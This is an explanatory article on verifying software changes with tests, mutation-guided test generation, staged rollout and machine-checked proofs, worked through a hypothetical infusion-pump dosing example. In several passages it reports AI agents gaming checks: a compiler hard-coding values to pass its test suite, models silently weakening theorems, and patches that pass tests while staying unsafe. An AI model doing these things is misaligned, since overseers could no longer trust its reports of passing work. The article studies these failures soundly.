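# Verifying safety-relevant software changes before deployment with automated checks

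## How a software change is proposed, checked and released

In automated verification before deployment, an automated procedure, the *check*, decides without human judgement whether an edit to existing software may go into use. A person, a search program or an AI model first proposes the edit, called a *candidate change*, and the software's owner releases it only if the check accepts it. The check may be a set of tests, a measurement such as running time, or a machine-checked mathematical proof. The stakes are highest for *safety-relevant properties*, requirements whose breach could harm people, expose protected data or disable a critical system.

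Changes to working software often introduce defects. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those 242, a change made after the software's initial production and distribution had introduced the defect. The FDA reported these figures in its guidance *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). The figures are old, but the guidance is still in effect except for one section, which a later FDA document replaced.

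The number of changes is also growing faster than the number of people who could read them. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate productivity, but they are a fair measure of how much there is to check. Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), and one proposed change there went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

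### The propose-and-check loop

The loop starts with a *checkable objective*, a goal precise enough to check whether a candidate meets it. "Make the program faster" does not qualify because it doesn't specify how much faster, on which machine, or how much correctness may be lost. Anthropic uses a checkable version of this goal in a test it repeats for each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic sets the goal and the measures of success in advance.

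Many reasonable questions about software cannot be written as rules that a program can apply. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) mentions whether an outside component is safe and whether a newly disclosed vulnerability affects the version in use. The evidence for both questions lies partly in documentation and security advisories, which are hard to turn into such rules.

Next, a developer may write a candidate change, a search program may generate many by recombining existing code, or an AI model may draft one. The proposer's skill affects how soon an acceptable candidate is found, but not what acceptance establishes. This arrangement, which Mitchell and Wang call generate-and-check, is attractive because the argument for correctness does not rest on the model.

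Automated checking depends on keeping the check out of reach of whoever proposes the change. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten AI coding agents (models that edit and run code on their own) chains of twenty requests on real projects. The agents worked in one isolated environment, and the grading program ran in another, using tests the agents never saw.

The check then runs. An AI model that reads the candidate and votes on it would also count as a check, though so far a weak one. When Cuadron and Gupta asked the ten models to judge finished implementations, the models were right 53% of the time. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which makes it useful as an additional check but far too weak to be the only one.

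If the candidate fails, the proposer is told, and the amount of detail in that feedback matters. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta sent their agents one message saying only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair. The share of chains that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59% on average. With two of the models, they also tried repeating the message, and found that naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of repetition. A proof tool can give even more specific feedback by identifying the statements it could not prove. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that targets those statements in its next repair.

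Retries also have drawbacks. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the repair round also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke along the way, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The proposer also learns a little about the check from each verdict, so a long enough run of retries may produce a candidate that fits the tests and not much else.

The loop ends when the check accepts a candidate or the budget runs out. If the budget runs out, the old software stays in use. *Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering* (Alshahwan, Harman and colleagues, 2024) describes such a loop at Meta. The loop discards code that fails any filter and cannot be repaired, and a human does the final review of the rest.

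Only the exact version that passed should be released. If a developer edits a line afterwards, even harmlessly, the acceptance no longer applies. It therefore helps to keep a *certificate*, a record that a named check accepted an exact version of the software under stated assumptions. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024) describes a test-writing tool that does part of this by documenting how much each change it submits increases test coverage.

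### A hypothetical infusion pump

Consider an infusion pump, a bedside device that pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate. Suppose that its software has so far accepted only orders that state the dose per hour, and that the hospital now wants it to accept doses per minute as well. The pump's rate is in millilitres per hour, so the new calculation needs a factor of 60:

rate (mL/h) = dose (µg/kg/min) × weight (kg) × 60 / concentration (µg/mL)

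Suppose a 70 kg patient is to receive dopamine, a drug used in critical care, at 5 µg/kg/min from a bag containing 1,600 µg/mL. The infusion rate is 5 × 70 × 60 / 1,600 = 13.125 mL/h. VCH-PHC's *Intravenous Infusion Chart* (2017), a hospital dopamine chart, uses the same formula and gives 13 mL/h for this patient. Suppose also that the last step of the program rejects any rate above 20 mL/h as a safety limit.

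If a candidate drops the factor 60, it computes 5 × 70 / 1,600, or about 0.22 mL/h, and the patient receives a sixtieth of the intended dose. This rate is well within the safety limit, but it can still be harmful. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* names both under-infusion and over-infusion as results of software errors in real pumps.

### Tests, specifications and proofs

A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with what it should be. Entering 5, 70 and 1,600 exposes the missing factor if the test requires a result of 13.125, but the faulty program passes if the test requires only a rate between 0 and 20. A *false acceptance* occurs when a check accepts a change that is wrong.

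*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a real case in which an AI agent had to repair code that sent text to the operating system's command line and let an attacker insert commands. The agent's patch added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed the available tests because they contained only harmless inputs.

More tests reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. If the pump accepts doses up to 50 and weights up to 200 kg, both in steps of 0.1, there are a million possible orders at a single concentration. A computer could run all of them, but it would need a million correct answers to compare with, which in practice means a second program that is itself correct. Keystrokes, alarms and timing would also need testing. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research*, comprehensive testing of a whole system is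 beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems.

A *specification* states what the software must do or must never do. It is *formal* if it is written in a language that a machine can check, and *faithful* if it requires exactly what its writers intended. "The rate never exceeds 20 mL/h" is too weak to be the pump's whole specification. If the motor moves in steps of a tenth of a millilitre, "The rate equals 13.125 exactly" is too strict, and a check based on it would reject good changes.

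Automated checks can also reject correct changes. *VerifierBench* (2026) compares two checks that AI agents wrote for the same repair to Django, a web framework. Both rejected all ten wrong changes. One accepted all four correct changes, but the other rejected them because it needlessly prohibited edits to a file that they changed.

A *proof* shows that the code meets a formal specification for every input the specification allows, and a small program, the *proof checker*, checks each step. One proof could cover all one million dopamine orders. Alshahwan and colleagues call proof a very stringent form of assurance, and testing a weaker form that is easier to achieve.

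But a proof shows only that a program meets its stated specification. There could be a valid proof that the candidate without the factor 60 never exceeds a rate of 20 mL/h, at least for this patient and this drug, and the safety step at the end of the program would extend the proof to every order. Qian and colleagues note that acceptance by the proof tool does not establish that the specification captures the requirement. They also describe a subtler error, in which the specification excludes valid inputs and so makes the proof artificially easy. For the pump, such a specification might cover only hourly orders.

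Proofs also leave parts of the system unchecked. The FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* includes a pump that registers one keystroke as several, so that a nurse enters 10 mL/h and the device records 100. A proof about the dosing formula takes the formula's inputs as given, so it would remain valid even if the keypad corrupted them. The keypad is therefore part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be correct for its conclusion to hold for the running system. The trusted base also includes the motor, the processor, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, and the proof checker.

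### Three claims that a certificate might support

A certificate might mean that the change does what was asked, that it breaks nothing that worked before, or that it violates no safety-relevant property. The pump can fail to meet any one of these conditions while meeting the other two.

The candidate without the factor 60 fails at what the hospital asked for. Hourly orders still work, and the limit holds.

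Another candidate might apply the factor of 60 to every order. This corrects the dopamine rate, but a dose ordered per hour does not need the factor, as *Intravenous Infusions with Weight Based Dosing* notes. For example, a 5 kg infant on a sedative at 0.2 µg/kg/h, from a solution with 4 µg/mL, should receive 0.25 mL/h. The altered pump delivers 15 mL/h, which is still under the limit. This is a *regression*, a change that breaks behaviour that was correct before. Errors of this size do reach patients. *Extended Infusion of Dexmedetomidine to an Infant* reports on a child who received a sedative at sixty times the intended rate for 20 minutes and recovered without noticeable lasting harm.

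A third candidate might calculate both kinds of order correctly but skip the safety step when it sends the new ones to the motor. A 100 kg patient on 10 µg/kg/min of dopamine would then receive 37.5 mL/h. The limit of 20 mL/h may well be wrong for this drug, since the hospital chart lists 38 mL/h as an ordinary entry for such a patient, but the candidate breaches the limit until someone changes it.

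| Candidate change | Does what was asked | Breaks nothing that worked | Stays within 20 mL/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the factor 60 | No: 0.22 mL/h instead of 13.125 | Yes | Yes |
| Applies the factor to every order | Yes | No: 15 mL/h instead of 0.25 | Yes |
| Bypasses the safety step | Yes | Yes | No: 37.5 mL/h |

In real code, too, a change can pass its own tests and break existing ones. Cuadron and Gupta used two groups of tests for each request: new tests that fail before the developers' change and pass after it, and existing tests that must keep passing. In 23% to 43% of attempts at a chain of requests, depending on the model, the model's change for a later request broke a test that had previously passed. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports 19 failures by one agent in which every test the agent had added passed but an existing test broke. If the agent had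 relied on its own tests, it would have reported success each time. To catch such failures, the FDA advises developers, in a passage reproduced by ComplianceOnline, to validate the individual change, then determine its effect on the entire system and retest vulnerable parts that were not changed.

Alshahwan and colleagues design their loop to guarantee that new code measurably improves on the original and does not regress. Neither guarantee covers a danger that the original code already had, or one that no existing test checks for.

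The clearest measurements of that gap come from security. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed code from projects with known vulnerabilities and asked six AI agents to rewrite it from instructions that described only what the code should do. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results passed the functional tests, but at most 25.1% also passed the security tests. Every task came from a place where programmers had already made a mistake, so ordinary code should do better, but passing the functional tests was clearly weak evidence that the code was secure.

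Conversely, Wu and colleagues point out that an attempt passes every security test if it implements nothing, just as a pump that never runs stays below 20 mL/h.

Work to establish one claim about a program can even undermine another. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), a model wrote programs to handle web traffic. Attacks on these programs succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests to work with, and 42% of the time in a setting where it repaired its code until all the functional tests passed. The repairs had introduced new weaknesses into the code that the tests exercised.

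### Three views of a passed check

Some people think layers of tests and measurements are enough to justify release, because each layer catches some of what the others miss. Advocates of proof argue that only a proof should be called a certificate, since tests leave almost all inputs untried. Safety engineers tend to doubt both views. They hold that safety needs evidence that no check supplies, such as how nurses use the pump and which hazards its designers never wrote down.

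Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can address, including how often changes that pass their tests are still wrong, whether formal specifications match what their authors meant, and whether it is practical to write proofs for large programs and maintain them as the programs change. Another question is what a proof assumes about the machine, the compiler and the people around it. When an AI system edits itself, a single change may alter the proposer, the software under test and perhaps the check.

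## The case for tests and measurements

Most software has no formal specification, and its owners would often struggle to write one. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program's true expected behaviour as often ill-defined and only partly knowable. People who favour tests conclude that requiring proof would leave most programs unchecked. They would accept a change if it passes a series of different checks, then release it to a few users first and monitor the results.

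Suppose an automated check misses one faulty change in five. If three such checks miss changes independently, together they let through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of the faulty changes, or fewer than one in a hundred. If all three miss the same changes, they still let through one in five. The case for using several checks therefore depends on how different they are as well as how many there are.

Alshahwan and colleagues put this view into practice with Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering, the loop they designed with guarantees of improvement and no regression. It borrows from genetic improvement, an older technique in which a search program alters existing code and keeps the variants that score better. Here a language model writes the variants. The filters can take too long to run while a programmer waits, so the method mostly works offline. To save time, the search can start with a small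 subset of the tests and add more as it continues.

The guarantee of no regression is only as good as the existing tests, so Meta first used the method to write tests. Its engineers wanted a reliable set of regression tests before they let a model change anything else.

### Filtering machine-written tests

TestGen-LLM, the tool described in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, adds tests to an existing test class, a group of tests for one component. It does not change the old tests, so it cannot weaken them. It measures improvement by coverage, the lines of code that the tests execute.

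Each new test has to get through three filters. It must build, meaning that the compiler accepts it. It must then pass five times out of five, because a test that passes only sometimes is a constant source of false alarms. Finally, it must run at least one line that no existing test runs. Meta tried this on 86 components of Instagram, with these results:

| Filter | Test classes with at least one new test surviving |
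|---|---|
| Builds | 75% |
| Also passes five times out of five | 57% |
| Also raises coverage | 25% |

The model had many attempts at each class, which raises these figures. In later use, 1,321 of 32,531 single attempts (about 4%) passed all three filters. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, so the method can work even with a model that is usually wrong.

Engineers accepted 73% of the tool's recommendations overall. On the Facebook app, where they had no special preparation, they accepted 144 of 280, rejected or abandoned 64 and never reviewed 61. Meta withdrew the other 11.

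One of the rejected tests got through the filters without checking anything, and an engineer noticed the problem. The test called a half-finished function, but the model had left a note that the comparison with the expected result was still to be written. The test built, and it passed every time because nothing in it could fail. It also raised coverage, because coverage records which lines ran, whether or not anything checks their results.

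TestGen-LLM's second filter discards any new test that fails on the current code. Such a test may have found a real bug or may expect the wrong answer, and the tool cannot distinguish the two cases. The surviving tests record what the software does now, including any bugs it already has, so they can catch regressions but are little use for finding old faults.

### Turning a worry into a check

Coverage also counts every line equally, but a company worried about privacy wants tests for the code where a mistake would expose someone's data. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener) that targets particular kinds of fault. It uses *mutants*, which are copies of a program with a fault inserted on purpose to see whether a check detects it.

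An engineer first describes the concern in ordinary language, for example by pointing to an earlier privacy bug. A language model then writes mutants, which are versions of the existing code that contain a similar bug. ACH discards mutants that do not build, those that existing tests already catch, and those that the model classifies as behaving the same as the original. The model then writes new tests, and ACH keeps a test only if it passes reliably on the original and fails on the mutant. This gives the program an objective it can check, whereas a goal like "protect privacy" is too vague.

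For the infusion pump, the concern might be unit confusion, and one mutant might be the version without the factor of 60. ACH would reject the test that accepts any rate up to 20 mL/h, because the mutant also passes it, and keep the test that requires 13.125 mL/h.

Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes (units of code) from seven of its platforms in late 2024. The model generated 31,677 mutants, of which 9,095 built and passed the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of those as truly different from the original code. ACH produced 571 new tests, and 277 of them ran no new lines of code. A filter that kept only tests that increased coverage would have discarded those 277, even though each caught a fault that every existing test had missed. This is good evidence that measuring coverage is different from measuring whether tests catch mutants.

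The process also tolerates mistakes by the model. Foster and colleagues examined 381 mutants by hand and found that in 93 of them the model had only added a comment, usually describing a bug that did not exist. Such a mutant wastes computing time but cannot produce a bad test, because no reliable test can pass on the original and fail on an identical program.

Engineers from WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140, again 73%. However, they rated only 36% as possibly or definitely related to privacy, and 37% as definitely unrelated. They kept many of the others because they covered awkward cases. Foster and colleagues guarantee that a test builds, passes reliably and catches a fault that no existing test catches, but they say only that it is likely to be relevant to the original worry. The model guesses how to turn the worry into a mutant, and no automated filter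 in ACH checks that guess. The same model wrote the mutants and the tests, so if it misunderstands what counts as private, both may share the mistake.

The acceptance rate is also a fairly soft measure. Messenger's engineers accepted 90 of 100 tests and WhatsApp's accepted 50 of 91, although the WhatsApp group rated its tests as slightly more relevant to privacy. Foster and colleagues suspect that team culture explains the difference. Acceptance means that an engineer thought a test worth keeping, but it doesn't show that the test will ever stop a privacy breach.

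### Tests written for a single change

TestGen-LLM and ACH write tests to guard against future changes. Becker and colleagues estimate that such tests fail on only about 1% of the changes they are run on. Their newer system writes tests for a specific change once it arrives, then discards them afterwards. It looks for tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one.

A failure of this kind may come from a fault or from the intended change. If the hospital wants its pump to accept doses per minute, a test that requires the pump to reject them will fail even if the new version is correct. The system therefore uses a language model, which tries to infer the purpose of the change from the new code, title and summary, then lists faults that could arise in implementing it. The system inserts each of those faults into the old version, writes tests that catch them, and runs the tests on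 the real change. It does this overnight for changes that an automated risk score has flagged.

Of the tests written this way, 6.4% passed on the old version and failed on the changed one, compared with 0.8% to 2.0% of the tests that Meta's older tools wrote without using the change as input. The system produced at least one such failure for 7.9% of the changes it tested.

Most of these failures were false alarms, so Becker and colleagues added a sorting step. Several AI models score each failure, and a separate program applies fixed rules. For example, a test that requires an exact number of calls to some function is probably too strict. A value that changes from true to false when nobody edited the expression that defines it deserves a closer look. The models' and the rules' results agreed only modestly, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign that the two supply different information.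 Dropping the failures with the lowest scores cut the human reviewers' work by about 70%.

In autumn 2025 the team sent 41 engineers a short message describing a change in behaviour and asking whether they had expected it. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production. An engineer could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, so the tests seem worth the effort. They are more an alarm system than a check, though, because an engineer decides what each failure means. About four in five messages were false alarms, even though reviewers had screened the failures before sending them, so the trial does not support Meta's (2026) claim that the tests need human review only when they catch a bug. The trial also does not show how many faulty changes went unnoticed.

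### Patching security flaws

Intent matters less when a program crashes. Many security flaws let an attacker crash or corrupt a program with a specially made input, and nobody has to infer whether the crash was intended. That input can serve as the test for a repair:

1. Run the input on the current version and confirm that it crashes.
2. Have an agent write a patch, and rebuild the program.
3. Run the input again and confirm that the crash is gone.
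4. Run the project's existing tests to look for regressions.

Rerunning the input that caused the crash shows whether the patch fixes it, and running the existing tests shows whether the patch breaks anything that worked before. If a step fails, the agent receives the error report and tries again.

The largest public trial of this loop was the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied it in *SoK*, using the organisers' data and the teams' code. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on projects based on real open-source software, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per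 task. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. Just after the final, DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, 12 of which the teams had patched.

The organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs that all the teams had found. This is a tougher check than replaying a team's own input, because different inputs can reach the same flaw by different routes. By this test, 83.8% of the winning team's patches and 79.2% of the runner-up's were correct. Two other teams scored only 31.7% and 23.3%, mostly because they had submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two projects.

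Zhang and colleagues noticed that the more accurate systems had extra filters. Some replayed several crashing inputs, some had a model criticise the patch, and one followed each patch with five minutes of *fuzzing*, which means running the program on large numbers of generated inputs. All the patches from the team that used this last system were correct. This is only weak evidence for layering checks, because the team that scored 23.3% also fuzzed its patches, and Zhang and colleagues think the perfect score partly reflects which flaws the other team happened to patch.

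A patch can also stop a crash by hiding the symptom. Zhang and colleagues found wrong patches that had passed the tests, and so did Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*.

CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that fixes security flaws, checks its changes in several ways. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) lists fuzzing, differential testing (running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results) and an AI model that looks for unintended differences between the two versions. In its first six months, the project contributed 72 security fixes to open-source software, including fixes to a codebase of 4.5 million lines. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

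CodeMender can also rewrite code to prevent a type of flaw. Google used it on parts of libwebp, an image library with a flaw that attackers exploited in 2023 to break into iPhones. The agent added annotations that make the compiler insert a check wherever the code might read or write outside its allotted memory. Popa and Flynn say that these checks would have made the 2023 flaw unexploitable.

Google opened a preview of its CodeMender agent to customers in July 2026. According to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026), the agent now builds a working attack and runs it in an isolated environment to confirm that a flaw is real, then writes and tests a patch. A developer must still approve the result. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel quote satisfied customers but give no success rates. Google's models have improved since then. According to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities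 in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a vulnerability benchmark, but developers cannot tell from that score which patches to trust.

Outside the competition, Meta and Google use these filters but have a person make the final decision on each new test and patch. Those reviewers deserve part of the credit for the good record. Having people review every change will be hard to sustain as the number of changes grows.

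### Staged release and automatic rollback

A change that passes every earlier check can still fail on machines and inputs that the testers didn't have. A *staged release* serves as a further check, using real users' machines and inputs. The owner first gives the new version to a small group, perhaps 1% of users, and compares its crashes, errors and response times with those of the old version. If the figures stay within set limits for long enough, the new version goes to 10% of users, then to half, then to everyone. If any figure crosses its limit, a program restores the old version without waiting for a person (an *automatic rollback*).

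Meta introduced TestGen-LLM cautiously, sending engineers 8 submissions at first and then 17, 42 and 280. One of the first eight contained four nearly identical tests, so the developers changed the tool to measure what each test added on its own. Meta's main code repository receives more than 100,000 changes a week, so a small flaw in a tool can quickly be repeated many times.

The chance of finding a fault during a rollout stage depends on the size of the stage and how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault strikes one session in 10,000 and the first stage covers 1,000 sessions. The chance that nobody meets the fault is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. The stage would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance that the fault occurs at least once. Even then, a single crash would probably not trigger a rollback, since the old version crashes occasionally too.

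Rollback works well for harms that show up quickly in the metrics and that the old version can undo, such as a page that loads slowly. It comes too late for a leak of private data, because nobody can take back what strangers have already copied. If the new version has corrupted stored records, restoring the old code does not repair them. Some faults appear only after the last stage of deployment, such as an error in a calculation that runs once a year.

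Suppose the hospital installs, on a single pump, the candidate that omits the factor of 60. The software does not crash, and the rate stays within its limit, so the pump's figures look normal. The first sign of trouble would be the patient's condition. Starting with one pump limits how many patients the fault can reach, but it does not protect the patient on that pump.

Security fixes have the opposite problem, because waiting is dangerous. Once a patch is public, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not updated. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports Google's claim that an AI framework turned patches into attacks with no human involved. Users in the last group of a slow release remain exposed until they get the update. The owner can shorten the stages, but then has to rely more on the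 tests that ran before release.

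## The case for requiring a proof

Advocates of proof want it because it covers every possible input, including those that nobody tested. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof tool Lean and now works at Amazon Web Services (AWS), grants that tests catch bugs quickly and cheaply. But in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he points out that it is hard to say how much confidence passing tests should give.

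De Moura's other argument is that proposers can learn to fit the tests and nothing else. His example is a C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents, which he says hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. He concedes that random testing would probably have caught this, but he thinks a sufficiently adversarial proposer could get around any fixed testing strategy. An attacker who had read the tests could plant a bug that they miss.

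The proposer's skill and motives matter much less if it has to supply a proof along with the code, because a small proof checker examines every step of the proof. Zoe Paraskevopoulou, a computer scientist in Athens, describes this approach in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) and argues that if the compiler has also been proved correct, users need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the approach "vericoding" in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. A person writes the formal specification, and an AI model writes the program and the proof.

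A proof is safe from gaming only if the proposer cannot change the statement it has to prove. De Moura says that a proof cannot be gamed, but Paraskevopoulou warns that language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. The software's owner therefore has to decide on the statement first and keep it out of the proposer's reach, as Cuadron and Gupta did with their tests.

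### Preconditions, postconditions and the pump

A statement about a piece of code usually has two parts. The *precondition* is what must be true before the code runs, and the *postcondition* is what must be true afterwards. Computer scientists write the two as a *Hoare triple*, named after Tony Hoare:

{P} C {Q}

The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. It guarantees nothing if P is false, and showing that C finishes requires a separate proof.

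Suppose the infusion pump's last step caps the rate at 20 mL/h instead of rejecting the order. For doses per minute, the code is:

r := dose × weight × 60 / concentration
rate := min(r, 20)

The precondition P is that the dose and weight are at least 0 and the concentration is greater than 0. The postcondition Q is that 0 ≤ rate ≤ 20. The usual method of proof works backwards from Q, replacing each variable with the expression that the code assigns to it:

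1. The last line sets the rate to min(r, 20), so Q will hold if 0 ≤ min(r, 20) ≤ 20.
2. The smaller of r and 20 can't exceed 20, so the upper limit always holds. The lower limit holds if r ≥ 0, because then both numbers are at least 0.
3. The first line sets r to dose × weight × 60 / concentration, so this expression has to be at least 0.
4. P guarantees that it is. Multiplying numbers that are at least 0 gives a result that is at least 0, and dividing by a positive number doesn't change that.

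The proof covers every valid order, and nobody had to work out a single correct rate. It depends on the precondition, because a dose of −5 for the 70 kg patient would give a rate of −13.125 mL/h, and a concentration of 0 would give no rate. Some other part of the software, such as the order screen, has to keep such values out.

De Moura sees this as a strength. If the order screen's postcondition implies the dosing function's precondition, the two parts are certain to fit together, which separate tests on each part would not show.

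Preconditions can also limit a theorem in ways a user might not expect. De Moura describes an experiment in which an AI agent translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The agent proved that compressing and then decompressing a file always returns the original, provided the file is smaller than 1 GiB. The agent chose that limit because it was enough to complete the proof. Larger files may also decompress correctly, but the theorem does not cover them.

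The postcondition decides how much the proof is worth. This one is too weak to catch a missing factor of 60. A stronger one would be:

rate = min(dose × weight × 60 / concentration, 20)

A candidate without the factor cannot meet this requirement, so it has no valid proof, and a check that requires one would reject it.

### Solvers and proof checkers

Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for the language Rust, try to find proofs automatically. The programmer writes the preconditions and postconditions next to the code. The tool works out the formula that must hold, much as in the steps above, and passes it to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that would make the formula false. Loops usually also need an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass.

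In Lean and Rocq, a person or an AI model writes the proof, often with help from automated tools, and a small core program called the *kernel* checks each step. Lean's kernel is a few thousand lines long. De Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean proofs can also go through other checkers, two of which are themselves verified. A solver is much larger, and anyone who accepts its answer without a proof has to trust all of it.

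Before Lean, de Moura created Z3, one of the best-known solvers. A presentation by Lean (2026) credits Z3 with helping to catch thousands of defects at Microsoft, but describes its proofs of whole programs as too brittle, because minor edits to the code broke them. This is a serious problem for a check on software changes, which might reject an edit only because the solver could no longer find a proof.

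De Moura also complains that a solver's pass-or-fail result gives an AI model nothing to learn from. He is not a neutral judge of Lean's rivals, and this complaint seems overstated, because a solver that disproves a formula can often supply a *counterexample*, a specific input for which the program goes wrong.

A solver can also run out of time or give up. Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014), in *Automating Regression Verification*, measured how often this happens with a tool that tries to prove that two small programs always return the same result. They gave it 23 pairs of programs that were equivalent and nine that were not, with a limit of ten minutes per pair, and ran it with two different solvers:

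| Solver | Equivalent pairs proved | Different pairs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Eldarica | 20 of 23 | 9 of 9 |
| Z3 (2013 version) | 4 of 23 | 9 of 9 |

Z3 timed out on 19 pairs of equivalent programs, and Eldarica proved 16 of them equivalent, so a timeout is poor evidence that a program is wrong. These solvers are old and the programs were tiny, but timeouts also occur with newer solvers and larger programs.

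When Lean's kernel rejects a proof, the proof has a mistake or a gap, but the theorem may still be true and another proof may work. A check that releases only proved changes will therefore reject some good ones. Advocates accept this because the old software stays in use, but if the rejected change was an urgent security fix, the old software remains vulnerable.

### Code that carries its own proof

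In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) used the term *proof-carrying code* for a program shipped with a proof that the recipient can check. They wanted the core of an operating system to run small programs from untrusted sources at full speed. Their main example was the packet filter, which looks at each message arriving from a network and decides whether to pass it to an application. A faulty filter running inside the operating system could overwrite anything in memory.

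Their method has four steps:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. For packet filters, the code may read only the message and a small scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, and may never jump backwards, so it cannot loop forever.
2. The producer writes the filter and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient works out, from the code it actually received, the formula that must be true for that code to be safe.
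4. A proof checker confirms that the enclosed proof proves that formula. If it does, the filter runs with no further safety checks.

The third step protects against tampering. If someone alters the code in transit, the recipient will normally derive a different formula, and the old proof will not prove it. An attacker could replace both the code and the proof, but the new code would still have to obey the policy.

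The checker was about five pages of C. It took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds to check the proof for each of four filters, and the filters ran about ten times as fast as those in the standard system, which checked every step as it ran. After 1,200 messages, or little more than a second of traffic on the measured network, one of the filters had saved as much time as checking its proof had taken.

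The proof had to use the machine's arithmetic, which differs from ordinary arithmetic. Adding 8 to a number and then subtracting 8 gives back the original only if the original fits in a 64-bit processor register. Necula and Lee included this condition in their rules. The pump proof above would also have to use machine arithmetic, because a very large product can wrap round and become negative on a real processor.

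Necula and Lee's policy had no postcondition for packet filters, so a filter that selected the wrong packets would still have passed the check. They certified a safety-relevant property and left the filter's owner to find out whether the filter worked.

*Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) applies the idea to code from language models. The user picks a safety property from a list, such as "no file path may contain two dots in a row", which stops an attacker from reaching files outside a permitted folder. The system adds a matching precondition to every function that accesses the file system, and the model has to write Dafny code that provably meets it.

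In Kamran and colleagues' one case study, GPT-4 had to write a function that adds a file name to a folder's path. Its ordinary Python version would have accepted "../../etc/passwd", which leads out of the folder. Its Dafny version passed the verifier at the first attempt because GPT-4 had added preconditions that ruled out such names. This is a legitimate solution, but it leaves the calling code to reject bad file names. Kamran and colleagues also checked that the new preconditions did not contradict one another. If they had, the proof would have been valid but worthless, because no input could have satisfied them.

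### Learning from counterexamples

When a solver rejects a candidate program and supplies a counterexample, the proposer can use it in the next attempt. *Counterexample-guided synthesis* builds a method on this. The proposer keeps a list of inputs and looks for a program that is correct on all of them. The verifier then searches every valid input for one on which the program is wrong. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list and the proposer tries again. If it proves that no such input exists, the program is finished.

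For the pump, let the specification require a factor of 60 for doses per minute, no factor for doses per hour, and a cap of 20 mL/h on both. A run might go like this:

| Candidate | Counterexample | Candidate's rate | Required rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses the factor | 5 µg/kg/min, 70 kg, 1,600 µg/mL | 0.22 mL/h | 13.125 mL/h |
| Always uses the factor | 0.2 µg/kg/h, 5 kg, 4 µg/mL | 15 mL/h | 0.25 mL/h |
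| Uses the factor only for doses per minute, but does not cap them | 10 µg/kg/min, 100 kg, 1,600 µg/mL | 37.5 mL/h | 20 mL/h |
| Uses the factor only for doses per minute, and caps every rate | None exists | | |

Each counterexample rules out every program that makes the same mistake on that input, so the search can narrow quickly. The second candidate handles the first counterexample correctly, and the third handles the first two, so both would have passed a check that used only the inputs collected so far. The verifier checks each candidate against all valid inputs, so a program that is correct only on the collected inputs still fails.

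The method is not guaranteed to finish. If there are infinitely many possible programs, the proposer may never reach a correct one. The verifier may also time out in any round.

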